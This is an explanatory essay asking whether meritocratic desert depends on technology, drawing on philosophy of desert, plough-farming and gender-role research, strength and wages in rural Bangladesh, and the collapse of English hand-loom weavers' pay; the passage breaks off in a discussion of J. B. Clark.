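# Does meritocracy depend on technology? Desert, merit and economic reward

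## What it means to deserve a job or an income

Meritocracy is the ideal that jobs, and usually incomes, should go to people according to merit. The word also refers to a society that distributes them this way. The idea is much older than the word, which first appeared in print in Britain in the 1950s, mostly as a term of criticism. A 1958 satire by the sociologist Michael Young made it famous.

Merit means a quality or record of action that qualifies a person for a particular position or reward. Strength and precise work are merits in a bricklayer, but a judge needs different ones. The traits that qualify people for well-paid work have changed over the centuries, partly because tools and machines have changed. Some critics think this counts against the meritocratic ideal. If strength brought rewards with one set of tools and intelligence brings them with another, they ask why we should think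 clever people deserve to be rich. Whether the critics are right depends largely on what "deserve" means.

### The parts of a claim to deserve something

Philosophers usually treat desert as a relation with three parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the formula "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is a person, M is some treatment, and B is a fact about the person, known as the desert basis. For example, a student deserves a high grade because she wrote an excellent paper. Much of the modern discussion starts from *Justice and Personal Desert* (Feinberg 1970, first published in 1963), in which the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a person who deserves something must do so because of "some possessed characteristic or prior activity". A recent paper, *Desert is a dyadic relation*, disputes the three-part view and treats the basis as the ground of the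 relation instead of a part of it. This dispute makes little difference to questions about pay, since on either view anyone who claims to deserve a salary must explain why.

The basis for deserving something has to be a fact about the person, so nobody can deserve prison for someone else's crime. This condition, the aboutness principle, is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of an innocent man whose punishment would have good consequences. That is a fact about him, but he plainly does not deserve punishment for it. The same problem arises with wages. "Has a skill that employers happen to want this year" can be true of a programmer, though most of what makes it true lies outside her, in the machines, the customers and the number of other people with the same skill. The aboutness principle does not settle whether a fact like this can be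 a desert basis, which is close to the centre of the dispute over technology.

Some philosophers, including John Rawls, also require that the person be responsible for having the basis for desert. The usual counterexamples are people who have suffered something. Diners made ill by a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation, and a sick child deserves care, although neither the diners nor the child caused the illness. These cases show that the requirement does not hold for all desert. But they concern help or redress for a loss, so they do not rule out a narrower requirement that a person who deserves a *reward* must be responsible for whatever earned it.

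The basis must also fit the thing deserved, as a crime fits prison but not a medal. Feinberg doubted that anyone could prove judgements of fit and compared them to the judgement that crimson and orange clash.

The agreement about fit does not extend to wages. Suppose an employee works hard, produces a lot, is loyal to the firm, and needs money because of illness in the family. His colleagues may all agree that he deserves a raise but disagree about which of these facts is the reason. McLeod (1995) examines theories of deserved wages based on effort, market value and compensation in *On being deserving*, and finds fault with the prominent versions.

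Feinberg took the compensation view. In an appendix that Grant Babcock, an editor at Libertarianism.org, quotes at length, he argued that income is neither a prize nor a reward, and that people can deserve more of it only as compensation. A garbage collector, for example, deserves extra pay for foul work he does because of bad luck or lack of opportunity. On this view, if desert alone determined incomes, everyone would end up with the same overall balance of benefits, a consequence Feinberg called startling. He did not recommend equal incomes, because unequal pay may encourage hard work and make even the smallest shares larger, and because he considered desert only one moral consideration among several.

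### What the rules promise

A person can have a good claim to something without deserving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) gives the example of a race in which every blonde runner gets a ten-second head start, and a blonde narrowly beats a brunette. Under the rules, the medal goes to the blonde. She has a legitimate expectation of it (many philosophers say "entitlement"), meaning a claim that she has only because the rules in force promise it. But the brunette deserves the medal, because she ran faster. Her desert is pre-institutional, meaning that it does not depend on the existing rules, so it can serve as a standard for judging them. By that standard, the head start should be removed. Libertarians recognise no such standard. In their view, the blonde ought to keep the medal if all the runners entered freely and nobody misled them about the rules.

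A more general doubt about pre-institutional desert is that all desert may come from institutions, since nobody can deserve a raise at a steel mill in a world without steel mills. Defenders answer that an institution determines which thing a person deserves, but the reason they deserve anything lies in what they did. They think someone alone on Earth who built a shelter and grew crops would deserve the benefit of them.

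An employment contract is one of the rules that create legitimate expectations. A programmer who has signed one has a claim to her salary, and no theory about technology changes that. But legitimate expectations can't settle whether an economy should offer programmers contracts so much better than other people's, because those expectations depend on the contracts already on offer.

In everyday English, "she merits the prize" and "she deserves the prize" are interchangeable, but philosophers who separate merit from desert do so in incompatible ways. David Miller uses "merit" for admirable qualities in general and "desert" for results that a person is responsible for, so a man may merit admiration for the good looks he was born with but not deserve it. Owen McLeod has called merit a kind of desert, while Louis Pojman treats desert as a kind of merit. Jeppe von Platz applies "desert" to a person's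 character and "merit" to its effects in the world, and John Lucas does the reverse. Thomas Mulligan's usage, in which merit is one possible basis of desert, is the most useful for discussing pay. It lets us say that a person is the best-qualified applicant, and in that sense has merit, without settling whether she deserves what the job pays.

### Aristotle's proportion

Aristotle gave the oldest precise statement of how rewards should follow merit. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he held that a distribution is just when the ratio between two people's shares equals the ratio between their merits, so equal shares are just only when the merits are equal. If A and B each have a merit of 1 and C has a merit of 2, a just division of 100 units of some good gives 25 to A, 25 to B and 50 to C.

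If the first set of numbers measured strength, the same three people could instead be judged by their skill with figures. If A scores 2 and B and C each score 1, the shares become 50, 25 and 25. C's share has halved, although he is no weaker and the rule has not changed. The *principle of merit* is the general rule that rewards should follow merit, whatever merit consists of. The *content of merit* is the set of traits that a society treats as merit. Aristotle's arithmetic expresses the principle but does not specify the content.

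Aristotle wrote that everyone agrees just distribution follows merit "in some sense", but that democrats identify merit with free status, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence. He narrowed the choice in *A Treatise on Government* (better known as the *Politics*), where he argued that the best flutes should go to the best flute player, even if other people surpass him in birth and beauty by more than he surpasses them in music. An advantage counts only if it bears on "the business in hand". This test excludes many advantages, but it does not establish what the business in hand is when the thing to divide is the income of a whole economy.

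Aristotle discussed prices separately from shares based on merit. When a builder trades with a shoemaker, they need to work out how many shoes equal a house. He thought the common measure was demand, because people who did not need one another's goods would not exchange them. A modern wage does not fit neatly into either discussion. Those who defend high pay as deserved treat it as a share that should match merit, but it is also a price that changes with demand.

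### Two rules and a condition

Present-day meritocrats hold that a job should go to the best-qualified applicant and that income should be proportional to contribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the income rule with a garden that several people plant, water and weed. If Lane contributes twice as much over the season as Rory, Lane deserves twice as much of the harvest. David Miller connects the two rules by arguing that hiring by merit is the policy that generally brings incomes closest to contributions. If an employer passes over the best candidate, he argues, she can complain that she lost the chance to earn what her contribution would have been worth.

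Someone can accept the rule for jobs and reject the rule for incomes. Adam Swift and Gordon Marshall describe the view that there is good reason to hire by merit, because a society is more productive when people do what they are best able to do, but that the people hired do not therefore deserve higher pay. Someone who holds this view does not claim that the market value of a skill is deserved, so changes in that value raise no problem about desert.

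The income rule needs a measure of contribution. A common one in economics is marginal product, the output lost if one worker is removed and everything else stays the same. Another is the most that buyers would pay for what the worker makes. Measures like these treat a thing as valuable only because, and only to the extent that, consumers want it. They also leave unclear how much of the output to credit to the worker and how much to his equipment. Suppose a factory worker makes 100 widgets a day. He would make none without the factory, but the factory would stand idle without workers. Better machines may raise his output to 200 while he works exactly as he did before.

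Meritocrats make both rules conditional on equality of opportunity, which means that family background and discrimination do not decide who can compete for positions. Abolishing legal barriers is not enough to meet this condition. Brouwer (2025) explains in *Meritocracy* that most meritocrats want substantial public spending on children's schooling and health, and much less intervention once people are adults. They accept advantages that come from native intelligence but object to those from a rich or well-connected family.

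Equality of opportunity is a demanding condition, but meeting it would not stop technology from affecting how much people's talents are worth. Even if a country gave every child the same schooling and ended discrimination in hiring, some children would have a gift for something that the machines of their day have made valuable, and others for something that a machine now does for pennies.

### The contingency argument

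That observation is the starting point of an argument that the American policy writer Matt Bruenig made briefly in *Three More Thoughts on AI* (August 2026). He offers it as a note to himself and disclaims any novelty. The contingency argument, as this report calls it, holds that what counts as merit depends on technology, and that this weakens the moral claim of the people who get the rewards. Its steps are roughly as follows.

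1. As people now use the word, those who can produce more have more merit.
2. Which traits make a person productive depends in large part on technology. Strength and speed mattered when production was heavily physical; industrialisation handed much of that labour to machines, and intelligence took over.
3. The technology of any period is contingent. It could have been different, and it changes.
4. So the traits that count as merit are contingent too.
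5. People nevertheless read a moral meaning into the high incomes that certain mental traits now fetch. They believe that good people are doing well and bad people badly, and that the resulting inequality is a good thing.
6. The fact that a trait is productive under present technology cannot carry that meaning.
7. So the inequality lacks the justification that people give for it.

Bruenig's history is a sketch. He writes that stronger people were "presumably" able to produce more, and he cites no wages. His opening claim about the word "merit" is also too hasty. Suppose Daryl is faster, more careful and more collegial than John, but both have applied to a factory full of racists who despise Daryl's race, so he would produce fewer widgets there than John would. Daryl is still the better candidate on merit. Ronald Dworkin once wrote that black skin would count as "merit" if it enabled a doctor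 to do a job better. He later took this back, remarking that height helps a basketball player to contribute and that nobody counts height as a merit. So merit and productivity can differ. This does little damage to Bruenig's argument, though, because he could drop the word and speak of the traits that bring high incomes.

Bruenig gives no separate argument for his claim that present productivity cannot justify a higher income. He thinks it is obvious once the history is in view, and calls the belief that smarter people are owed twenty times the income of others "pretty insane on its face". That belief may be insane, but a meritocrat who thinks contribution should be rewarded can accept the whole history and still reject Bruenig's claim, because the history gives her no reason to change her mind.

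### What would follow, and what it would take to show it

A reader could come away from the argument with any of three conclusions, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that the content of merit varies with technology. It is about history and economics, so evidence can settle it. The best evidence would be cases in which technology changed and a trait stayed the same, but its rewards rose or fell. Researchers would have to rule out other causes, such as new laws, a change in bargaining power, or a rise in the number of people with the trait. They would also have to study esteem separately from pay, since a skill can lose its market value and keep its prestige. Technology is unlikely to be the only influence on what counts as merit, since Aristotle's democrats and oligarchs had the same technology and still disagreed about what merit was.

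Wage data alone cannot establish the stronger conclusion that rewards for merit are therefore undeserved, because that conclusion also needs a premise about what people deserve income *for*. If they deserve it for effort, the conclusion has some force. When two people work equally hard and a machine halves the price of what one of them does, their incomes diverge even though they are equally deserving. If people deserve income for what they contribute, the machine may have reduced that person's contribution, in which case the lower wage is as deserved as the higher one was. And if Feinberg was right that income can be deserved only as compensation, high pay for intelligence was never deserved under any technology, so the history of wages is irrelevant to whether it is deserved.

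The step from technology's influence on rewards to a conclusion about desert also needs defending. Rawls argued that no one deserves greater rewards for talent or character, because both originate in fortunate circumstances. If he is right, this applies equally to the ploughman's strength and the programmer's intelligence, and technology adds nothing to the argument. An argument about technology has to separate luck in talent, the good fortune of having an ability, from luck in demand, the good fortune of living where and when somebody wants it. It then has to show that luck in demand undermines desert even if luck in talent does not. This is difficult because the winner of a sprint seems to deserve the medal even though the organisers could have held a marathon. But runners can choose their event, and nobody chooses which century to be born in, so the comparison may make the meritocrat's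 case look stronger than it is. David Schmidtz offers a different defence, which Babcock summarises. He argues that people can come to deserve their talents and opportunities by what they later do with them, in which case good fortune at the start does not settle what they deserve.

The most ambitious conclusion is that the principle of merit itself arose from one technological period and will pass with it. Changes in what counts as merit are not evidence for this. A society that rewarded strength and later intelligence was following the same principle throughout. Bruenig worries that some new indicator may replace intelligence and leave the hierarchy as steep as before, but the principle would survive that change too. To support the conclusion, someone would have to find societies with other technologies where people thought it right to distribute rewards by birth, need or equal shares,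 and then show that technology explains the difference better than religion or law does.

Pojman claims to find the idea of justice as desert or merit in every known culture, which would be some evidence against the view that the principle depends on technology. Yet the Confucian tradition applied merit to government office but not to incomes, and when Aristotle spoke of distributing money he meant a common fund, not wages. The principle may therefore be ancient for offices and fairly recent for pay. Even a recent origin would not refute it, because many true beliefs became common only when some economy made them useful. A critic would also have to show that people would have come to believe in merit whether or not the belief was true.

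## Physical strength in plough farming and in a warrior society

The contingency argument starts from Bruenig's story that physical strength once made people productive, then lost much of its value because of machines. Economists have used the history of the plough to test a claim close to the first half of this story.

### The plough and the hoe

In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed that differences in women's position originated in farming tools. In shifting cultivation, farmers work the soil with a hoe or a digging stick. In plough farming, someone has to pull the plough or control the animal that pulls it, which takes upper-body strength, grip strength and bursts of power. Men have more of all three on average, and preparing the soil takes about a third of all farming time. So in plough societies men tended to work in the fields and women in the home, and people came to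 think of this arrangement as natural.

Economists say that a technology complements a skill when it makes the skill more valuable, and substitutes for it when it does the same work. Bruenig mentions only machines that substitute for strength, but if Boserup was right, the plough seems to have complemented it.

Strength was only part of Boserup's explanation, though. Ploughed fields need less weeding, which women and children usually did. A woman looking after a small child can also put down a hoe more easily than she can leave a team of oxen. Both would have pushed women out of the fields even if they had been as strong as men.

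*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested the hypothesis with the Ethnographic Atlas, a database describing 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation. The Atlas grades each group's farm work from 1 (done only by men) to 5 (done only by women), and the average is about 3. Groups that used the plough scored 0.88 points lower than other groups with similar climates, animals, settlements and political organisation.

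A smaller sample of 186 societies records who did each task. With the plough, women's score was 1.18 lower for preparing the soil, 1.29 lower for planting and 1.19 lower for tending crops. Strength alone doesn't easily explain this, because planting seeds takes little of it. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the three tasks, but if strength were the only cause, the drop should have been clearly larger for soil preparation.

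### Norms that outlast the plough

Alesina and colleagues matched 7,612 living languages to the groups in the Atlas to estimate what share of each country's people had plough-using ancestors. They then compared countries with similar incomes and histories. Where everyone descended from plough users, the share of women in the labour force in 2000 (51% on average across countries) was about 12 percentage points lower than where nobody did. The share of firms with a woman among the main owners was 15 points lower. Ancestral ploughing accounted for only about 6% of the variation in women's participation, so most of the differences between countries have other causes.

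A correlation like this could also arise if societies that already kept women at home were readier to adopt the plough. To address this, the economists looked at which cereals suited each group's land. Wheat, barley and rye benefit from ploughing because farmers must prepare large areas of deep, fairly flat soil in a short time. Sorghum and millet benefit much less. The two groups of cereals have similar yields and uses, and attitudes to women don't affect whether the local soil and climate suit wheat or millet. Crop suitability can therefore serve as an instrument, a variable that predicts which groups adopted the plough for reasons unrelated to their earlier attitudes. Plough use predicted in this way was still associated with less equal gender roles today. The method would give misleading results if land suited to wheat affected women's lives in some other way. Controls for soil depth,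 slope, temperature and rainfall reduce that risk but don't remove it.

Another test used the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. They grew up under the same laws and in the same labour markets as their neighbours, so differences linked to their ancestry probably came from beliefs passed down in families. Those with plough-using ancestors held less egalitarian views about gender roles, and the women among them were less likely to work.

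Comparisons within countries gave more mixed results. In census records covering 4.5 million women in eight countries, women from plough-using ethnic groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district. There was no clear effect in Mongolia, where people lived mainly from herding, or in the Philippines, for reasons that are unclear. In separate opinion surveys, the link between plough use and women's employment disappeared when the economists compared districts within the same country, although the link with attitudes remained. The economists suspect that the surveys measured ancestry too crudely, because they recorded each person's district but not their ethnic group.

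One survey question was whether "men should have more right to a job than women" when jobs are scarce. In Iceland 3.6% of people agreed, and in Egypt 99.6% did. Agreement was more common in districts with a plough-using past. This view conflicts with the principle of merit, since it would give a job to a man even if a woman could do it better. If Boserup was right, a rough rule that once reflected who was more productive at ploughing became a privilege of birth and survived in places where hardly anyone ploughs.

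This complicates the claim that what counts as merit follows technology. At any given time, people's ideas about who is suited to a job may reflect their ancestors' tools more than their own. How long these ideas lag behind technology also varies. Among American women aged 35 to 44, the share in the labour force rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970. The surviving norm violates the principle of merit, so a meritocrat can welcome all this evidence as counting against custom more than against merit.

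### What strength paid in rural Bangladesh

The plough research compares men with women, so it does not show whether stronger men earned more than weaker ones. Pitt, Rosenzweig and Hassan studied that question in rural Bangladesh, where roughly two-thirds of men farmed, pulled rickshaws or did other manual work (*Human Capital Investment and the Gender Division of Labor*, 2010; later version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012).

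The 2010 paper treats each worker as a bundle of strength and skill, which different occupations reward differently. Leaving out a scaling constant, the wage is

W = p × H^α × B^(1−α)

where H is the worker's skill, B is strength ("brawn"), and p reflects the value of the work. The number α, between 0 and 1, shows how much the occupation depends on skill. Suppose one man has a strength of 4 and a skill of 1, and another has the reverse. In an occupation where α is 0.25 and p is 1, the strong man earns 2.8 and the skilled man 1.4. If new equipment raises α to 0.75 and p stays the same, they swap wages, though neither man has changed. This is the first part of the contingency argument in miniature.

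The data came from surveys of the same villages in 1981–82, 2001–02 and 2007–08. Field staff measured what individuals ate over 24 hours and recorded their activities, height and weight. The economists then estimated the part of each person's body mass that food, activity, age and similar factors did not explain, and treated it as a natural endowment. They also tested grip strength, which averaged 37 kilograms for men and 24 for women.

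A man whose endowment was one standard deviation above average had a 5.9% stronger grip and earned about 7% more per day, despite having roughly half a year less schooling. Larger men did no worse on a reasoning test than smaller men with the same schooling, so their shorter schooling probably did not reflect lower ability. Among women, extra body mass added little to grip strength, and larger women got, if anything, slightly more schooling.

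Pitt and colleagues explain the men's shorter schooling by what they could earn without it. Boys aged 10 to 15 with larger endowments were less likely to be in school and more likely to be working. Choosing work over school may be sensible while strength pays, but if a machine later takes over the work, a boy who made that choice would lose the value of his strength and lack the schooling that might have replaced it. Luck in the demand for abilities can thus affect which ones people develop, as well as how much they earn from those they have.

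*Brains versus Brawn* (Behrman, Hoddinott, Maluccio and colleagues, 2009) found weaker evidence in Guatemala that strength raises pay. In records covering 35 years, both reading skill and fat-free body mass went with higher wages. But people's circumstances and choices affect their bodies and their reading as well as their pay, and once the economists allowed for this, only reading skill had a significant effect. Pitt and colleagues got a similarly weak result for strength in Bangladesh when they assumed that it paid equally well in every occupation. When they let its value vary, body mass raised pay in the occupations of 64% of male workers, and schooling raised it only in the least strenuous ones, such as clerical work and tailoring. The Bangladeshi result therefore depends partly on assuming that the value of strength varies between occupations. That assumption is plausible, since it is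 hard to believe that a strong grip is worth as much to a clerk as to a rickshaw puller.

Even in this economy, strength did not put people at the top. In the estimated wage equation, p was lower for strenuous work than for light work. The model's explanation is that where strength is plentiful and skill is scarce, skilled tasks must have a higher price or be more productive. A trait can be essential to most of an economy's production and still earn little because many people have it. Bruenig does not consider this possibility when describing an age in which physical ability was the "primary indicator" of merit.

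Neither the Bangladeshi nor the Guatemalan study tracks how pay for strength changes as machines arrive, so neither tests the second half of Bruenig's story. Pitt and colleagues do mention Michelle Rendall's model of the American economy, in which technical change that reduces the value of brawn explains part of the rise in women's wages and employment. That fits his story, but a model built to include such change is weaker evidence than a record of strong workers' pay over time.

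The Bangladeshi data also give a reason not to credit technology with every change. Between 1981 and 2002, girls overtook boys in rural secondary schools while farm wages hardly moved, so the economists ruled out new production technology as the cause. Their model suggests that better health contributed, because boys who absorb more of their food grow stronger, and stronger boys have more to gain from leaving school for manual work. The economists did not estimate how much of the change this explains.

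### Williams's warriors

In *The Idea of Equality* (2005), an essay first published in 1962, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that gives great prestige to its warriors, who need great physical strength. At first, warriors come only from certain wealthy families. Reformers then open the class to everyone through a competition, but the wealthy families still provide nearly all the recruits, because the poor are too undernourished to be strong. The wealthy insist that opportunity is now equal. They say they "exclude people for being weak", and that it is merely unfortunate that the poor are weak.

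Williams thought most people would find this answer feeble and even cynical. Everyone knows that poverty causes undernourishment, which causes weakness, and the society could do something about it. He concluded that equality of opportunity requires both a relevant test and an equal chance for people from every section of society to pass it. When a candidate's disadvantages are curable, we should regard them as something done to him and not as part of who he is. The causal chain in the example is realistic. In the Bangladeshi villages, eating 10% more calories raised a person's weight relative to height by an estimated 2.4%, other things equal.

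Williams then asked how far this reasoning might go if surgeons could remove inherited differences in brain structure, but only the rich could afford the operation. Poorer children would seem to lack equal opportunity even though their disadvantage was genetic. He observed that if everything about a person were controllable, equality of opportunity and absolute equality would seem to coincide.

Suppose the warrior society feeds and trains all its children equally well, so that the only differences left are differences in strength that nobody can remove. The competition is then as fair as anyone can make it, but it still isn't obvious that the strongest, who win, deserve their prestige.

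Williams's account of merit helps with this question, though he did not take it up himself. He argued that illness is by its nature a reason for medical treatment, but that people can reasonably dispute which merits are reasons for which goods, and that when they do, they also disagree about the nature of the good. The warriors receive two goods, a position and the prestige attached to it. Strength is plainly relevant to the position, because the duties require it. Whether it is relevant to the prestige depends on what the prestige is for. If it is thanks for protecting everyone else, the warriors deserve it to the extent that they do so. If it honours effort, a weaker candidate who trained harder and lost may deserve more of it than the winner. If it is compensation for danger, which is closer to Feinberg's view of income, it should go to whoever faces the danger, and the strongest warrior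 has no special claim.

Suppose the society then acquires guns, which weak people can fire as well as strong ones. A boy born after this may have the same body as the old champions and train just as hard, yet his strength earns him nothing. He differs from them only in the luck of whether strength is in demand. As with wages, this is a problem if rewards should follow effort, but not if they should follow contribution. The old competition was fair in how it chose the winner, but that doesn't show that strength should have been rewarded.

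Williams's essay does suggest that we owe this boy respect. Williams describes a man who spends his life trying to build a machine that could not possibly work. In a history of technology, the man is only a failed inventor, but from what Williams calls the human point of view, his aims and constant effort still matter. That is an argument for respecting people whose abilities turn out to be useless, though it does not entitle them to the rewards of success.

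### Custom, property and power

In these cases, technology affected what strength could accomplish but did not determine who got to use their strength. In the Bangladeshi sample, 40% of men had a stronger grip than the strongest woman, so her grip was at least as strong as that of the other 60%. An employer who hired purely for grip strength would choose mostly men but would sometimes prefer a woman to a man, whereas a custom that reserves ploughing for men excludes women however strong they are.

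Custom also gave women strenuous work. In the sample of 186 societies, women did nearly all the water fetching, which scored 4.64 on the five-point scale, and somewhat more than half of the carrying of heavy loads. If tasks had simply gone to the stronger sex, men would have done most of this work.

Property also mattered in rural Bangladesh, where people without land did more strenuous work, and men from families with larger holdings had less strenuous occupations and more schooling. A man with land could manage a farm while others did the physical work. In Williams's society, wealth instead buys the food that makes the warriors strong, because strength there leads to high rank. Tools can help explain why farm labourers and warriors both need strong bodies, but not why warriors have so much more prestige.

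## Hand-loom weavers and the wage for an unchanged skill

Historians can follow the pay of cotton weavers in northern England as machines arrived, which the studies of strength in Bangladesh and Guatemala did not do for their workers. The weavers worked at home on hand looms, a technology thousands of years old. A good weaver did much the same work in 1830 as in 1790, but between those years his earnings rose well above a building labourer's and then fell far below.

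### The spinning boom and the power loom

Cloth merchants, called manufacturers, gave the weavers yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid by the piece. Women had long spun the yarn by hand in their cottages. In the 1780s spinning mills supplied large amounts of cheap yarn, and the manufacturers needed far more weavers to turn it into cloth. The economic historian Robert Allen (2017) estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that Britain had 37,000 cotton weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820.

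Their earnings rose too. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have at that ratio, which is about a third more than the labourer earned. Allen calls the extra a rent, which in economics is income above what it takes to bring a worker or resource into use. The weavers earned this rent because spinning machines complemented their skill. The same machines substituted for the skill of the women who spun by hand, large numbers of whom lost their work.

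Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little about machinery, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without making it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1802. Its shuttle crossed the cloth only 35 times a minute on average, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But a mill could run for 12 to 14 hours a day and employ women, who earned less than the hand weavers. A new machine for stiffening the yarn also allowed one woman, with an assistant, to mind two looms.

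Allen calculates that Horrocks's loom could break even at 33 crossings a minute because cloth was expensive, at about 300 pence a piece. If weavers had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage, the same cloth would have cost 245 pence, and the loom would have needed about 70 crossings a minute to break even, a speed engineers reached only around 1820. So the weavers' high pay helped bring about the machine that ruined them. This result depends on a detailed model of a mill's costs, but Irish linen offers some support for it. Cotton power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, yet Ulster's weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s because their labour was cheap. Power looms spread there after the Famine reduced the number of workers and wages rose.

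Allen's figures for cotton show how fast the change came in Britain.

| Year | Cloth woven by power | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 1% | 208,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 10% | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1832 | 55% | 227,000 | 100,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60,000 | 225,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 10,000 | 400,000 |

Weavers' pay fell sooner than the table might suggest. According to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, weavers could earn up to 23 shillings a week at the start of the century but only 5 to 8 shillings by 1826, a year of deep depression in the cotton trade. Power looms probably wove less than half of all cotton cloth then. Competition from power looms can lower the price of cloth before they make most of it, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall in pay. Weaving was easy to learn, and the good years had drawn many people into it. A parliamentary committee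 later blamed machinery along with wartime taxes, changes to the currency, exports of British yarn and competition among manufacturers working for low profits.

Before the boom, hand weavers earned 70% of a building labourer's wage. By the middle of the century they earned a quarter to a third of it, so they had lost much more than their rent.

### The petitions to Parliament

Weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for help. In 1811 a House of Commons committee considered petitions from Lancashire and Scotland. Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c* records that the committee lamented the distress but rejected any interference with wages. It opposed grants of money even more firmly, believing they would raise unlimited expectations and upset the balance of employment between trades. In 1809 Parliament had awarded Cartwright £10,000 because others had infringed his patents.

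In April 1826 crowds in east Lancashire spent four days breaking power looms. A committee on emigration considered the weavers' situation the next year, and UMass Dartmouth's *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (2017) reproduces part of its report. The committee saw little hope that a revival of trade would bring the work back. It accepted that weavers could not easily move to other trades, because those were full. It favoured paying for them to emigrate.

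Hansard records that in March 1834 an MP presented a petition from the Bolton area with 10,000 signatures and another from 45 manufacturers. The petitioners wanted an inquiry and suggested local boards as a remedy. Select committees then sat for two years, and in 1835 John Maxwell, the member for Lanarkshire, asked leave to introduce a bill to regulate wages. Hansard's *hand loom weavers* reports that Maxwell cited a weaver who had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797, enough to buy 281 pounds of flour. In 1834 the same man earned 5 shillings and sixpence, enough for 81 pounds, although he worked two hours a day longer.

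The government opposed even the introduction of the bill. Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister for trade, said that it would encourage a delusion and hurt the weavers most. John Bowring, a free trader who had sat on the committee, asked what would happen if the law fixed a price of 10 shillings and a starving weaver could find work only at 9. He also described the weavers of Dacca, in Bengal, many of whom had died of hunger after English machine-made cloth took their markets. He said no wage law could have saved them. He wanted British weavers to change trades where they could, or to learn design. The House voted 129 to 41 against allowing the bill to be introduced.

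None of the reported speakers argued that the weavers deserved 5 shillings and sixpence. Henry Labouchere, who spoke against the bill, called them "this meritorious class of persons". William Gillon, who supported it, pointed out that Parliament had voted £20 million to slave owners in the West Indies when it abolished slavery, and offered to second a grant of the same size for the weavers. Maxwell quoted a man who had woven for forty years and expected to end up under the harsh new system of poor relief, which "he felt he did not merit".

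A royal commission at the end of the decade offered little more. One of its assistant commissioners, W. E. Hickson, reported that young weavers were either earning better wages or leaving the trade. He pitied the old, who had waited for better times until their sight and strength failed and they could do nothing else. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history that quotes him, presents the trade as already doomed and treats helping weavers leave it as a task for charity more than for the state. It also notes that some hand weavers kept their work only because they accepted such low pay that a machine would hardly have saved their employers money.

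### How the wage changed when the weaver did not

A formula from introductory economics shows how technology can alter the pay of a worker who stays the same. Suppose that output, Y, depends on the amount of equipment, K, the number of workers, L, and the state of technology, A:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

The number a, between 0 and 1, shows how much output depends on equipment. When the workforce is large, the marginal product of labour (the output lost if one worker leaves) is very close to the rate at which Y changes with L. Differentiating with respect to L, while keeping A and K fixed, gives

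marginal product = (1−a) × A × K^a × L^(−a) = (1−a) × A × (K/L)^a

Competition pushes the wage towards the amount a worker adds. If a worker adds more than the wage, employers gain by hiring and bid against one another until the gap closes. If a worker adds less, an employer gains by letting someone go.

Let a be 0.5, with 100 units of equipment, 100 workers and A equal to 2. Total output is 200 and the wage is 1. If A rises to 3, output rises to 300 and the wage to 1.5, though nobody works harder or knows more. If A stays at 2 but the number of workers rises to 400, crowding lowers the wage to 0.5.

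In this formula better technology always raises the wage, because there is only one product and one way of making it. The hand weaver stood outside the mills where technology was improving, and their progress reached him through the price of cloth. Allen works out a weaver's weekly income by taking the price of a piece, subtracting the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's costs and income, and multiplying the remainder by the number of pieces woven in a week. Suppose a piece sells for 300 pence, yarn and the manufacturer take 200, and a man weaves two pieces a week. He earns 200 pence, or 16 shillings and eightpence. Then the mills bring the price down to 240 pence. If yarn and the manufacturer still take 200, he earns 80 pence, or 6 shillings and eightpence. A 20% fall in the price of cloth has cut his pay by 60%, because the whole of the fall comes out of his share. (Yarn prices change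 too, so real cases are less stark.)

Meritocrats who want income to match contribution have to decide whether this weaver's contribution has fallen. He still weaves two pieces a week, and his cloth keeps people just as warm. But his marginal product has fallen because he is easier to replace. If he stopped weaving, buyers could now get similar cloth from a mill for less than they used to pay.

It isn't obvious that being easy to replace should make someone less deserving. Suppose two lifeguards rescue a swimmer together, and either could have done it alone. The swimmer would have lived without either one, so each has a marginal product of zero, yet the swimmer surely owes thanks to both. Marginal product also depends on holding everything else fixed when a worker is removed. The legal scholar Daniel Markovits would instead ask how much output an economy would lose after it had reorganised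 to do without certain workers.

Counting pieces of cloth is a poor alternative because it gives no way to compare a weaver with a bricklayer and would credit a man for weaving cloth that nobody wanted. A theory of contribution seems to need some measure of what the work is worth to other people, and that measure will change when their alternatives improve.

### Clark, Knight and Hayek

In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark addressed the charge that employers rob workers of part of what they produce. If the charge were true, he wrote, workers would have a right to become revolutionaries. He replied that competition, if it worked without friction, would give "to every agent of production the amount of wealth which that agent creates". If he was right, a low wage is not evidence that an employer has robbed the worker. Clark left open whether paying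 people what they create is just in the highest sense, which he considered a question of pure ethics.

The weavers' market did have friction. Weavers worked in scattered cottages, which made it hard to bargain together, and Gillon accused some employers of grinding wages down as far as they could. So 5 shillings and sixpence may have been less than a weaver's marginal product. Even if it was equal to it, Clark's word "creates" has the odd implication that Maxwell's weaver would have created nearly five times as much wealth in a week in 1797 as in 1834, when he was doing the same work for longer hours.

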